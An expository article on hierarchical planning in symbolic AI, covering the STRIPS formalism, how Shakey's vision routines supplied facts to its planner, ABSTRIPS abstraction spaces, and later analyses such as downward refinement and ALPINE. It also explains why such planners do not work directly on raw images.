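# Hierarchical Planning in Symbolic AI since the 1970s, and Why It Does Not Work Directly on Images

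## What a symbolic planner takes as input

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field's beginnings to around 1966 and the need to make a wheeled robot act on its own. The robot was Shakey, at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Its builders wrote a planner for it called STRIPS, and a simplified form of the STRIPS notation is still in use.

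A hierarchical planner works at more than one level of detail. It may solve a coarse version of the problem first and then fill in the missing steps, or it may start from one large task, such as moving a box next door, and break it into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. Researchers have built such planners since the 1970s, traditionally using symbols, which are discrete tokens such as `box1` or `InRoom` that a program manipulates by rule. A camera does not produce these tokens, so people often say that symbolic hierarchical planners cannot work directly on images. How true this is depends on which part of the planner they mean.

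### Facts, operators and goals

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, specified a planning problem by an initial situation, a set of operators and a goal. They wrote the situation as a collection of logical statements. The simplest statements apply a predicate, which is a property or relation, to named objects: `InRoom(box1, room1)` is true when the box is in Room 1 and false otherwise. A complete description of the situation at one moment is a state, and for a symbolic planner the state is simply the set of facts that are true. (Fikes and Nilsson used the phrase "world model" for such a set. Today it usually means a model that predicts what follows from an action.)

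An operator describes an action. Its precondition lists what must be true before the action is possible, and its effects list what the action changes. STRIPS splits the effects into a delete list of facts that stop being true and an add list of facts that become true.

The two lists address a serious difficulty in an earlier system by Cordell Green, which treated the whole planning problem as one theorem to prove. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the published paper, pointed out that Green's approach needed extra axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged. One axiom had to state that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and after each move the system might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place. Researchers call this the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by adopting the convention that an operator specifies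 only what it changes and every other fact carries over into the next state.

The modern textbook version is leaner than the original, which allowed arbitrary formulas of first-order logic and ran a theorem prover over them. In the definition that Aiello and Georgievski give, a classical planning problem has four components, ⟨F, O, I, G⟩. F is the set of all facts that could be true. O is the set of operators, each with its three lists pre, del and add. I is the initial state and G the set of goal facts, both drawn from F. An operator is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all of its preconditions, and applying it yields the new state

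*s′* = (*s* − del) ∪ add,

that is, strike out the deleted facts and then put in the added ones. A plan is a sequence of operators in which each is applicable in the state that the previous ones have produced, and whose final state contains G. The usual notation for writing all this down is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

Classical planning assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, that only the planner's own actions change the world, and that the initial state is complete and fully observable. Later research often relaxes these assumptions. The last one matters most for images because it requires that someone or something has already turned the scene into a full list of facts.

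### A robot, a box and a door

Suppose a robot has to push a box from Room 1 through a door into Room 2, and that the robot itself starts in Room 2. The problem is a mirror image of one that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, worked through in full. The initial state consists of five facts:

```
InRoom(robot, room2)
InRoom(box1, room1)
Box(box1)
Connects(door1, room1, room2)
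Connects(door1, room2, room1)
```

The goal is a single fact, `InRoom(box1, room2)`. Two operators are available. One of them, written out, is:

```
PushThru(b, d, r1, r2)
   Push object b through door d from room r1 into room r2.
   precondition:  InRoom(b, r1), InRoom(robot, r1), Connects(d, r1, r2)
   delete list:   InRoom(b, r1), InRoom(robot, r1)
   add list:      InRoom(b, r2), InRoom(robot, r2)
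```

The planner replaces the parameters `b`, `d`, `r1` and `r2` with the names of particular objects. The other operator, `GoThru(d, r1, r2)`, moves only the robot and has the same lists without the lines about `b`.

STRIPS finds the plan by working back from the goal. The fact `InRoom(box1, room2)` is missing from the initial state, so the program scans the add lists for an operator that would supply it. `PushThru` does, with `box1` for `b` and `room2` for `r2`. The preconditions of `PushThru` now become a subgoal, an intermediate state to reach first: the box and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must lead from there into Room 2. The listed facts settle that the room is `room1` and the door is `door1`, and they leave one condition unmet, `InRoom(robot, room1)`. An instance of `GoThru` would add that fact, and its own preconditions already hold. The result is a plan of two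 steps:

```
GoThru(door1, room2, room1)
PushThru(box1, door1, room1, room2)
```

After the first step the robot and the box are both in Room 1, and after the second they are both in Room 2. STRIPS searches for a plan using means-ends analysis, in which the program picks operators that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. This method came from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver.

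The procedure only manipulated formulas, without moving a robot or looking at a room. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, which transforms one set of formulas into another, from the action routine that drives the motors. Their planner could solve a problem in which the robot pushes a box under a light switch, climbs onto the box and turns on the light, although the real robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches. The names are also arbitrary to the program, so replacing `box1` with `x17` everywhere gives the same plan. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the sensory inputs or situations of which it is true. It ties `box1` to a particular object on the floor, and in the example above the reader has supplied it without noticing.

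### Why search is expensive, and what subgoals save

A two-step plan hardly needs a hierarchy, but planning gets hard when there are many objects or the plan is long. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. A single operator for loading a container onto a truck at some location then has 250 × 250 × 720 = 45 million instances. In the worst case, deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. The worst case is a poor guide to typical problems, though, and good heuristics help planners solve many large ones.

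Suppose five actions are applicable in every state. A 12-step plan is then one of 5¹² candidate sequences, or about 244 million. If the planner knows two intermediate states that a good plan passes through, one after step 4 and one after step 8, it can solve three four-step problems separately. Each has 5⁴ = 625 candidates, so the total drops to 3 × 625 = 1,875. In general, *b* choices per step and *n* steps give *b*ⁿ sequences, while cutting the plan into pieces of *k* steps gives (*n*/*k*) × *b*ᵏ. If the pieces stay the same size, doubling the length of the plan only doubles the work. A 24-step plan has 3,750 candidates with the pieces and about 60 quadrillion without them. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1991) shows that, under a stated set of assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

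The calculation above depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the intermediate states are already known. A hierarchical planner has to find them by solving the coarse version of the problem, which takes extra work, and the coarse solution may have no detailed counterpart. The planner must then look for another. At 1,875 sequences per attempt, the planner in the example could try and discard about 130,000 pairs of intermediate states before it had done as much work as the search without subgoals. Other problems can leave less room for failed attempts. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang report experiments in which a hierarchy helped only when most coarse solutions could be refined into detailed ones. When most could not, planning with the hierarchy was sometimes slower than planning without it.

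The pieces also have to be independent, so that solving one does not undo another. If two of the three four-step problems interact, the planner has to search for one eight-step solution to both, which means 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences, plus 625 for the third problem. If all three interact, the count is back at 244 million. Bacchus and Yang make the same point for the general case, and add that a subgoal may be as hard to reach as the original goal, in which case splitting the problem does not reduce the search either.

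In the light-switch problem, subgoals interact on a small scale. To turn on the light, the robot must be on a box that is next to the switch. In the plan that STRIPS produced, the robot goes to the box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The robot can push a box only from the floor, so climbing on before moving it was wasted effort. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the extra steps to their search, which followed one approach in depth before trying others. Two unnecessary steps in a plan of six do little harm, but the same kind of interference between larger subgoals uses up the savings.

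### What a camera supplies

A raw image observation is the array of pixel values from a camera or screen, with no objects or relations marked. Even a small colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, each giving the strength of red, green or blue at one spot. No single number stands for a box or a door. A person looking at the picture can usually identify the objects and relations, but that information is spread over thousands of values. There are also far more possible pictures than symbolic states. The running example has four possible states, because only the locations of the robot and the box can change, while the number of possible 64 × 64 colour pictures, with 256 brightness levels per value, has almost 30,000 digits.

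STRIPS needs an initial set of facts, operators with preconditions and effects, and a goal, and the pixel array supplies none of these. A picture of the box in Room 2 is not equivalent to the goal `InRoom(box1, room2)`, because it also fixes the light, the camera angle and the exact position of the box. In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson wrote the inputs themselves. For a corridor with four rooms, three boxes and a light switch, they listed about thirty formulas as the initial state, along with seven operators and a goal formula for each task. A hierarchy needs additional input, such as a ranking of preconditions by importance or a set of recipes for breaking up tasks, which its designers usually express in the same vocabulary.

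Whether a hierarchical planner can work directly on images depends on which of its parts need symbols, and on who or what can supply them. Some parts may not need symbols. The arithmetic of subgoals, for example, requires intermediate states and a way to tell when one has been reached, but not predicates, so it would still hold if the states were pictures or vectors of numbers.

Traditionally, a person writes the planner's input, but programs can supply some of it. Shakey already had routines that extracted some facts from a camera, and researchers have since tried, and are still trying, to have programs learn the symbols themselves. According to *STRIPS-WM* (2026), methods for learning symbolic abstractions typically start from inputs that already separate the objects, state their relations or give continuous measurements of the scene, so part of the job is done before learning begins. *STRIPS-WM*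 itself starts from images and learns STRIPS-style operators that an ordinary classical planner can use in its search. *SCOPE* (2026) builds an initial set of predicates from raw visual observations and a description of the task, then extends the set as an agent explores its surroundings and handles the objects in them. The resulting plans follow the PDDL format.

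## Shakey: how an early planning robot got its symbols from a camera

Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS for Shakey, a robot with a television camera, so from the start the system had to turn pictures into facts. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972 and completed two versions of the system, in 1969 and 1971. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprinted the main technical reports on the second version, which could find a box with its camera, add the box to the facts that STRIPS used, and take another route if the box was in the way. STRIPS did not process the pictures itself. Separate vision programs extracted a few kinds of fact from them, in rooms that the team had arranged to make this easier, and people typed in the rest.

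### Five levels of control

*Research and Applications*, a 1971 report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, divided the Shakey system into five levels. The bottom level was the vehicle and its radio link to the computers. The vehicle had a motor-driven wheel on each side, a camera and a range finder on a movable head, and touch sensors ("cat-whiskers") around its edge. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them. The camera produced pictures of 120 × 120 or 240 × 240 points in 32 shades of grey, so each picture contained at least 14,400 numbers.

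The second level consisted of low-level actions, such as ROLL, TURN, PAN and SHOOT (take a picture). The third level combined these into intermediate-level actions, such as going through a doorway or pushing a box around obstacles. Each intermediate-level action was a table of conditions and responses. The program scanned the table from the top, carried out the first response whose condition was true, and then usually started again from the top. This let it retry a failed step, by default up to three times, before it returned control to the program that had called it.

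STRIPS, the fourth level, had an operator for each intermediate-level action it could use, and it strung these operators together into a plan. The fifth level was PLANEX, an executive program that ran the actions in the plan and checked whether they were working.

Shakey's control programs formed a hierarchy, but its planner, STRIPS, worked at a single level of detail. ABSTRIPS later added levels to the planning itself. Some finer planning did happen in Shakey's lower-level programs. For example, STRIPS needed only one operator to push a box across a room, because the pushing action worked out its own path around the other boxes. Nilsson wrote in 1984 that more recent hierarchical planners would suit a robot better than STRIPS.

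Shakey handled vision at the second and third levels. An intermediate-level action called a vision routine to check one particular fact, such as whether the path ahead was clear, and the routine recorded the result in the world model. The executive never requested a description of a whole scene.

### The world model

All the programs shared one world model, the set of facts from which STRIPS planned. (The 1969 system had kept two models, a grid map and a set of statements, and the burden of maintaining both was one reason for the redesign.) The team defined a set of primitive predicates for five kinds of entity:

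| Entity | Primitive predicates | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Wall faces | `type`, `name`, `faceloc`, `grid`, `boundsroom` | Where the wall is, which room it bounds, which parts the robot has yet to explore |
| Doors | `type`, `name`, `doorlocs`, `joinsfaces`, `joinsrooms`, `doorstatus` | Where the opening begins and ends, what it joins, whether it is open |
| Rooms | `type`, `name`, `grid` | Which parts of the floor the robot has yet to explore |
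| Objects | `type`, `name`, `at`, `inroom`, `shape`, `radius` | Position, room, shape and rough size |
| Robot | `type`, `name`, `at`, `theta`, `tilt`, `pan`, `whiskers`, `iris`, `override`, `range`, `tvmode`, `focus` | Position and heading, camera settings, touch sensors |

When the robot moved, its coordinates changed, and other facts could change too, such as which box it was next to. In the April 1971 design, the action routines had to update only the statements called "primitive". Every other statement carried a list of the primitive statements it depended on. When a program looked up one of these dependent statements, the system deleted it if any primitive statement on its list was gone.

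Raphael and colleagues describe experiments in which the robot's model began with 170 statements, a set they considered very large for an automatic problem solver. The statements covered seven rooms, eight doors and three boxes, with the positions of walls and doorways in feet. Experimenters could type such facts in at a teletype with the command ASSERT. The model therefore contained a complete floor plan and the names of everything on it before the robot took its first picture. The robot used the camera to correct this description and occasionally to add to it.

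### From a picture to a fact

The six vision routines did three jobs: they worked out where the robot was, checked for obstacles and located objects.

The robot estimated its position by counting the steps of its motors, and the errors accumulated. The model included an estimate of the probable error, which grew with every movement. When this estimate exceeded a set tolerance, a routine aimed the camera at a landmark whose position was already in the model, such as a corner or the edge of a doorway. The routine then calculated a correction from the difference between the landmark's expected and actual positions in the picture. This determined the robot's position to within 5 to 10 per cent of its distance from the landmark, and its heading to within 5 degrees.

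The obstacle routine, CLEARPATH, examined only the strip of floor the robot was about to cross. It looked for changes in brightness that might be the edge of an object, and returned "clear", "unknown" or "blocked". With "blocked", it also returned rough coordinates.

Locating an object took more work. The routine for this, LOBLOC, started from an approximate position and pointed the camera at it. From the model, it calculated where the wall met the floor in the picture, and it erased everything above that line so that skirting boards and door frames would not confuse it. It then divided the rest into regions of similar brightness and discarded the tiniest ones. To find the floor, it gave each region a score:

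*D*² = (1 − *A*/*A*max)² + (1 − *R*/*R*max)² + (1 − *B*/*B*max)² + ((*Z* − *Z*min)/60)²

Here *A* is the region's area, *R* is the square of its perimeter divided by its area, *B* is its average brightness and *Z* is the height of its lowest point in the picture. The routine took the region with the smallest score as the floor. A region that was the largest and brightest, had the longest outline for its size and reached lowest in the picture would score zero. The routine used a similar formula to pick the one or two neighbouring regions most likely to be sides of the box. It then traced the line where these sides met the floor and found the corners along it. Because the routine assumed that the box rested on the floor, each corner in the picture corresponded to one point in the room, and the coordinates went into the model.

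LOBLOC needed an estimate of the robot's position relative to the walls that was accurate to within about a foot, and at least two lower corners of the box had to be in view. The formula also did not define floors or boxes in general. It relied on floors being bright and boxes standing on them.

The team had also tried a more general approach. In a 1970 technical note, which Nilsson reprints, Richard Duda described a program that divided any picture of a corridor into regions, and proposed a method for labelling them as floor, wall, door, clock and so on. The method would use rules about which things can be neighbours, so that a region with a skirting board along its top edge was almost certainly floor. Duda had tried the labelling only on made-up examples. The region-finding program ran on real pictures, but in one it merged the floor with the wall to the left. No single label is right for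 such a region, and Duda had no obvious way to detect the mistake. General analysis was also slow, and the robot seldom needed all the information it would have provided.

### When a picture contradicted the model

PLANEX had to detect when a plan was no longer working. Along with each plan, STRIPS produced a table of the facts that each step needed and the earlier steps that supplied them. From the table, PLANEX could read off the facts that had to be true at any point for the remaining steps to succeed. Fikes and colleagues called such a set of facts a kernel. The two-step plan from the previous section, in which the robot fetches a box from Room 1, has three kernels:

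```
before GoThru:    InRoom(robot, room2), InRoom(box1, room1),
                  Connects(door1, room2, room1),
                  Connects(door1, room1, room2)
before PushThru:  InRoom(robot, room1), InRoom(box1, room1),
                  Connects(door1, room1, room2)
at the end:       InRoom(box1, room2)
```

After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest kernel whose facts were all true and ran the step that followed it. If the robot got stuck on its way through the door, the first kernel would still be true and PLANEX would run `GoThru` again. If the model showed that the box was already in Room 2, the last kernel would be true and the plan would be complete. PLANEX compared the plan with the model, not with camera images, so it could respond only to changes that an action routine had already recorded.

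Raphael and colleagues described two experiments in advance, which the team later carried out and filmed, according to Nilsson. In the first, a person typed an English instruction to block a certain door with Box 2. The robot was to cross a "mystery room", whose contents the model listed as unknown, and enter the room where the box stood. STRIPS produced a plan to go through one room into another and then block a door there, with parameters in place of the particular rooms and doors.

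While the robot was in the mystery room, the experimenters put a box in front of the door it was heading for. CLEARPATH reported an obstacle, and a second routine measured the object, named it `BOX3`, and recorded that it was blocking the door. The action could not continue, so control returned to PLANEX. PLANEX filled in the parameters of the same plan with different rooms and doors and sent the robot through the computer room instead. STRIPS would have had to plan again only if PLANEX had found no way to make the old plan fit.

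In this case, a program did create a new symbol from a picture and connect it to a real object. The routine also recorded, "perhaps optimistically" in the report's words, that the new box was pushable. The camera could not have checked this assumption, and the second experiment relied on it, since the task was to clear the door by pushing `BOX3` away.

The robot looked for new objects only in the mystery room, the one room with unknown contents. The system treated its lists of objects in the other six rooms as complete. If the robot bumped into something in the mystery room, a vision routine tried to locate an object there. After a bump in any other room, the system called the landmark routine and corrected its estimate of the robot's position. If somebody had carried an extra box into one of those rooms, the system would therefore have attributed the collision to an error in that estimate.

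### Rooms prepared for the camera

The team also adapted the surroundings to the vision programs, according to an account of the first system that Nilsson reprints. The objects were specially built boxes and wedges with flat, unmarked sides, painted evenly in red, grey or white. The team had first used black paint for strong contrast between neighbouring surfaces, but black reflected too little light for the range finder. Red looked fairly dark to the camera and still reflected enough light for the range finder. Evenly spaced fluorescent lamps, pale walls and a pale floor removed nearly all shadows. The floor tiles had no markings that the camera could detect, and a dark moulding ran along the foot of the walls.

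*Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective with contributions from two of the robot's builders, also mentions the painted blocks and the dark skirting boards. The robot used the skirting boards to correct its position.

Even in these rooms, CLEARPATH raised false alarms. When the team first ran it, they were surprised that it picked up the texture of the floor tiles at steep camera angles. They could fix this by ignoring short edges. Shadows and reflections could still look like obstacles, and for some of these cases the team saw no remedy except a more thorough analysis of the scene, which the special-purpose routines were meant to avoid.

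Paint and lighting could not fix every mismatch between a predicate and the world. An early design for the action of moving to the next room used three values of `doorstatus`. The robot went through if the door was open, took a picture if its status was unknown, and gave up if it was closed. In 1971 John Munson, another member of the group, discussed how states of the world relate to states of such a model, using the example of a doorway that is neither clearly open nor clearly closed. The value "unknown" does not cover this case because it stands for missing information, which a picture can provide. Even a perfect picture of a half-open door does not settle whether to record it as open or closed. Someone has to decide how wide a gap counts as open, and the sensible answer depends on the width of the robot and of whatever it is pushing.

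### Planning and vision as separate problems

SRI's first report, from 1966, set four ground rules, the third of which ruled out extensive research on visual pattern recognition. The researchers called vision probably one of the most important problems in designing such machines, but they wanted to study control programs. They expected existing vision methods to be "more than adequate" for surroundings rich enough to challenge those programs. Research on perception could continue independently.

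This expectation was wrong. Peter Hart, one of the builders, recalls in the 2017 retrospective that very little usable vision technology existed, so the team had to start its own vision research. This work produced, among other things, the modern form of the Hough transform, a method for finding lines in images. The account of the first system already shows a change of mind. It describes an appreciation of how complex real-world vision could be as perhaps the team's most important result in the area, and calls the team's first step towards a general capability "very small indeed".

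Planning research after Shakey largely took its symbols as given. Shakey's design made this easy, though it may not have caused it. Vision and planning were connected only through the world model, so anyone could replace the robot with a list of facts typed by hand and STRIPS would run exactly as before. Fikes and colleagues open their 1972 paper on plan execution with a scenario in which the robot "discovers" a box under a window, and they do not need to explain how.

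In the retrospective, Edward Feigenbaum divides the field's first decade, before Shakey, into a "cognitive" side, concerned with problem solving, and a "perceptual" side. The separation was therefore older than the robot, and Hart recalls that the project was meant to bring the subfields together. The team still had ideas to pursue when the project ended in 1972, because funding had moved from robotics to knowledge-based systems and speech understanding.

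After Shakey, planners kept the STRIPS notation, while the Hough transform, as Nilsson notes in the retrospective, ended up in cars that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane. Hart still sees a "chasm" between planning for a physical robot and writing a program that only has to print a plan. The claim that Shakey's design caused planners to take their symbols for granted is a later interpretation that none of the contributors makes. The view of critics such as Rodney Brooks that this whole style of robot was a mistake is also a later interpretation. The documents fit a more modest reading, in which the design made an existing division between planning and vision convenient, and the loss of funding ended a project that had forced researchers in both fields to work on the same machine.

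## ABSTRIPS: solving the important conditions first

STRIPS treated all the preconditions of an operator alike. When it planned how to fetch a box from a distant room, it worked out where the robot should stand at each door at the same time as which rooms to cross. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) described ABSTRIPS, a modification of STRIPS that plans with the most important preconditions first and adds the others in stages.

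Each stage takes place in an abstraction space, a simplified version of the problem in which the planner ignores some conditions. ABSTRIPS ignores only preconditions and leaves the initial facts, the goal and the operators' add and delete lists unchanged. An operator with fewer preconditions can be applied in more states, so a plan is easier to find, but the robot usually cannot carry it out until the planner has satisfied the missing preconditions.

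### How the program ranks preconditions

Every precondition of every operator has a number, its criticality. A person first supplies a partial ordering of the predicates, which is a rough ranking that allows ties. ABSTRIPS then works out the numbers as follows:

1. A precondition that no operator can make true or false gets the highest value.
2. The program takes the other preconditions in order, starting with the highest-ranked predicates. For each one it looks for a short plan that would achieve it, on the assumption that the preconditions it has already processed are true.
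3. If it finds such a plan, the precondition counts as a detail, and its criticality is the predicate's rank. If it finds none, the precondition gets a value above every rank in the person's ordering, though still below the value for unchangeable preconditions.

Sacerdoti's example is an operator for turning on a lamp. The object has to be a lamp, the robot has to be in the same room, the lamp has to be plugged in, and the robot has to be next to it.

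| Precondition | Rank from the person | Is there a short plan? | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Type(x, lamp)` | 4 | No operator can change it | 6 |
| `InRoom(robot, r)`, `InRoom(x, r)` | 3 | No | 5 |
| `PluggedIn(x)` | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| `NextTo(robot, x)` | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Bringing the robot and the lamp into the same room may take a long trip through the building, so the program finds no short plan and assigns this condition a value of 5, one more than the highest rank. Once they are in the same room, the robot needs only a few steps to plug the lamp in or walk up to it.

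The person's ranking affects the test's outcome. If the person had ranked `NextTo` before `InRoom`, the program would have looked for a short way to reach the lamp without assuming that the robot was already in the room. It would have found none, and so would have counted standing next to the lamp as one of the most important conditions.

One predicate can also have different values in different operators. Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* gives the hierarchy that this procedure produces for the STRIPS world of rooms, doors and boxes. The second-highest level contains all the preconditions about rooms, some about doors, and some about being next to an object. Other preconditions about doors and being next to an object are on lower levels, even though they use the same predicates.

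### The box and the closed door

The box problem from the opening section has hardly any details to postpone, so suppose that `door1` is closed and that positions within a room matter. `GoThru` now also requires that the door is open and the robot is next to it. `PushThru` now also requires that the door is open, the box is next to the door, and the robot is next to the box. The robot needs three more operators: `Open(d)` opens a door next to the robot, `GoTo(x)` moves the robot to `x` in the same room, and `PushTo(b, x)` pushes box `b` to `x` in the same room.

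If a person ranks `Connects` 4, `InRoom` 3, `DoorOpen` 2 and `NextTo` 1, the criticality values are the same as for the lamp. No operator can change which rooms a door connects, so `Connects` gets 6. `InRoom` gets 5, because the robot or the box may be many rooms away. A robot that is already in a room with the door can walk over and open it in two steps, and it can bring about any of the `NextTo` conditions nearly as quickly. The plan then grows from level to level:

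| Preconditions in use | Plan |
|---|---|
| Criticality 6 | `PushThru(box1, door1, room1, room2)` |
| 5 and above | `GoThru(door1, room2, room1)`, `PushThru(...)` |
| 2 and above | `Open(door1)`, `GoThru(...)`, `PushThru(...)` |
| All | `GoTo(door1)`, `Open(door1)`, `GoThru(...)`, `GoTo(box1)`, `PushTo(box1, door1)`, `PushThru(...)` |

At the top level, a single push is enough because the planner ignores that the robot is in the wrong room. The second level produces the two-step plan from the opening section. At each level, ABSTRIPS goes through the steps inherited from the level above. Before each step, it plans how to get from the current state to one that satisfies all the step's preconditions considered at that level. These intermediate states serve as subgoals, and the small plans that reach them fill the gaps in the inherited plan.

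Sacerdoti called this a length-first search, because ABSTRIPS plans all the way to the goal at one level before it considers any detail at the next. If a planner instead worked out the first step completely, down to where the robot should stand, before considering the second, it might do a lot of detailed work on a step that leads nowhere.

Sometimes a gap cannot be filled. Suppose `door1` is locked, the robot cannot unlock it, and a longer route leads through a third room. ABSTRIPS finds the problem when it considers the `DoorOpen` conditions. It returns to the level above, rules out the step that failed and searches for another plan there. The new plan may send the robot through the third room but still have it push the box through `door1`, which fails for the same reason. ABSTRIPS then has to return to the top level, where it chose that push, but it has not yet spent any time on conditions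 about which objects are next to each other.

### When a coarse plan can be completed

Sacerdoti's examples showed significant increases in problem-solving power over STRIPS, but Giunchiglia (1999) noted in *Using Abstrips abstractions* that some published results showed gains in efficiency and others seemed to contradict them. Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang (1991) argued in *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning* that part of the difficulty was that nobody had formalised this type of abstraction clearly enough to judge its value. They defined what it means to refine a plan from one level to the next. In the version Knoblock later used, the refined plan keeps all the steps of the coarse plan in the same order, and every new step helps to achieve a precondition that the coarse level left out.

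Bacchus and Yang stated a condition under which a hierarchy works well, called the downward refinement property. A hierarchy has this property if every coarse plan for a solvable problem can be refined into a detailed one. The planner may still have to search for the extra steps, but it never has to abandon a coarse plan.

The box problem with closed doors has this property if the robot can open any door from either side and can reach every room. Whatever route the coarse plan takes, the robot can walk to each door and open it. The property can fail if a door is locked. If there are two routes and one is locked, the problem is solvable, but a coarse plan that uses the locked route cannot be refined. If the locked door is the only way through, the property still holds, because it concerns only solvable problems.

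Most hierarchies lack the property, so Bacchus and Yang also calculated what happens when only some coarse plans can be refined. They modeled the search as a tree in which each node is a complete plan at some level and its *B* children are the possible refinements one level down. Each plan can be refined with probability *p*. They assumed that the gaps are independent and about equally hard, and that longer problems can have more levels.

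If *p* = 1, the work is linear in the length of the final plan, in line with Knoblock's 1991 result. If *p* is between 1/*B* and 1, an additional factor grows exponentially with the number of levels, roughly as powers of *pB*. For example, with ten possible refinements per plan and *p* = 0.5, *pB* is 5, so on average five of a plan's ten refinements can themselves be refined one level further, and each of those may still fail lower down.

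The planner therefore searches the most at intermediate values of *p*. When nearly all plans can be refined, it meets few dead ends. When hardly any can, it meets many, but most show up after a level or two. In between, it may refine a bad plan almost completely before the plan fails. Very low values also keep the amount of search proportional to the length of the plan, but Bacchus and Yang found this of little practical use, because a coarse plan typically has so many possible refinements that *p* is rarely below 1/*B*.

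Their model also lets *p* vary between levels. A hierarchy usually does better if the chance of refinement rises towards the detailed levels, so that plans fail early. This supports Sacerdoti's idea of starting with the conditions that are hard to achieve, as long as the program can identify them.

### Details that interfere with each other

ABSTRIPS decides which preconditions are details by testing them one at a time. Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, reconstructed the procedure, which Sacerdoti had described only vaguely, and found that it implicitly assumes the details are independent. The test shows that each detail is easy to achieve separately, but the planner has to achieve them together. If the details are not independent, ABSTRIPS can be slower than planning without a hierarchy.

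Knoblock's later article gives an example with five goals. Two boxes must end up in particular rooms, the robot must end up in Room 3, and two doors must be closed. ABSTRIPS keeps all five goals at every level, but at the higher levels it ignores whether a door is open when the robot goes through it. It therefore makes a coarse plan in which the robot takes a box into Room 1, closes the door and then leaves through the closed door. At a lower level, the planner adds a step to open the door, which undoes one of the goals. It must then either add steps to close the door again or go back and find another plan.

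Knoblock ran this problem on PRODIGY, a general-purpose planner, with and without a hierarchy. The third line uses a hierarchy from ALPINE, Knoblock's program.

| Planner | Time (seconds) | Nodes searched | Steps in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODIGY alone | 14.5 | 259 | 25 |
| With the ABSTRIPS hierarchy | 83.0 | 1,631 | 19 |
| With the ALPINE hierarchy | 10.2 | 114 | 19 |

The ABSTRIPS hierarchy also made PRODIGY significantly slower on 200 randomly generated problems. Knoblock concedes that the comparison is not completely fair to Sacerdoti. PRODIGY searches depth-first, while STRIPS picked the most promising option at each point and would probably have lost less time on a bad coarse plan. Both hierarchies still led to shorter plans than PRODIGY found alone.

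### How ALPINE builds a hierarchy

ALPINE needs no ranking from a person. It uses the operators, the goal and other information, such as the types of the objects, to work out which conditions might interfere with which others. It aims for a property that Knoblock calls ordered monotonicity, which means that the planner never changes a condition the coarse plan has established when it fills in details.

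ALPINE builds a graph of conditions, such as "a box is in a room". For each goal, it finds the operators used to achieve it. It draws an arrow from the goal to everything else those operators change, and to any of their preconditions that the planner may have to achieve first. It then does the same for those preconditions. An arrow means that achieving the first condition may involve changing the second, so the first must not be on a lower level. If the arrows form a loop, all the conditions in it have to share a level, so ALPINE merges them into a group. It then puts the groups in order.

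In the problem with the two doors, pushing a box into another room also moves the robot, so an arrow runs from the box's room to the robot's room. No arrow runs back, because the robot can change rooms without moving a box. The robot's room and the doors form a loop, since the robot needs open doors to change rooms and must be in the right room to open or close a door. ALPINE therefore puts the boxes' rooms on the top level, the robot's room and the doors together on the next level, and the `NextTo` conditions at the bottom.

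ABSTRIPS drops the postponed conditions only from the preconditions, whereas ALPINE also drops them from the states, effects and goals. The goal of closing a door therefore comes up at the same level as the robot's movements, so the planner detects immediately if it has shut the robot in. ALPINE builds a separate hierarchy for each problem. When the goals mention only boxes, it can treat whether doors are open or closed as a detail.

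ALPINE helped most on hard problems. In a version of the robot world with locks and keys, PRODIGY alone took 194.6 seconds and 4,069 nodes to solve one problem, but 19.2 seconds and 194 nodes with ALPINE. On 206 solvable problems from that world, PRODIGY took more than three times as long in total without ALPINE. The time saving was statistically significant only for problems with solutions of 40 steps or more, because on easier problems the time spent building and using a hierarchy offsets the time it saves. In the simpler world of the 200 problems, ALPINE did not make PRODIGY significantly faster, but on the hardest problems PRODIGY's plans were about 50 per cent longer without it.

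Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a coarse plan can be refined, so a locked door without a key blocks ALPINE's plans too. Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT revises ALPINE's hierarchy, using test runs to estimate how often plans can be refined. In their experiments, it produced better hierarchies than ALPINE.

In *Calculating Criticalities*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues questioned defining a detail as something a short plan can achieve, because a short plan may be hard to find. In their example, a workshop has to shape, drill and paint an object, and the paint operator works only on steel. ALPINE gives painting the lowest criticality, so a planner can choose an object and plan the shaping and drilling before finding that it should have chosen a steel object.

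Bundy and colleagues instead estimated how hard each condition is to achieve. They counted a condition as harder if fewer operators achieve it or if those operators have more preconditions. Painting then ranks above shaping and drilling because it also requires steel. The resulting hierarchies did better than those of ALPINE and HIGHPOINT on all the benchmark problems tested.

### Every level needs an existing list

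All these programs build their levels by deleting or postponing conditions in a description that a person has written. They can reorder the conditions but cannot divide them differently. Suppose the box problem used a single predicate, `Ready(d)`, to mean that the door is open and the robot and the box are in position. No ranking would then let a program plan for the door first and the positions later, because they would not be separate conditions.

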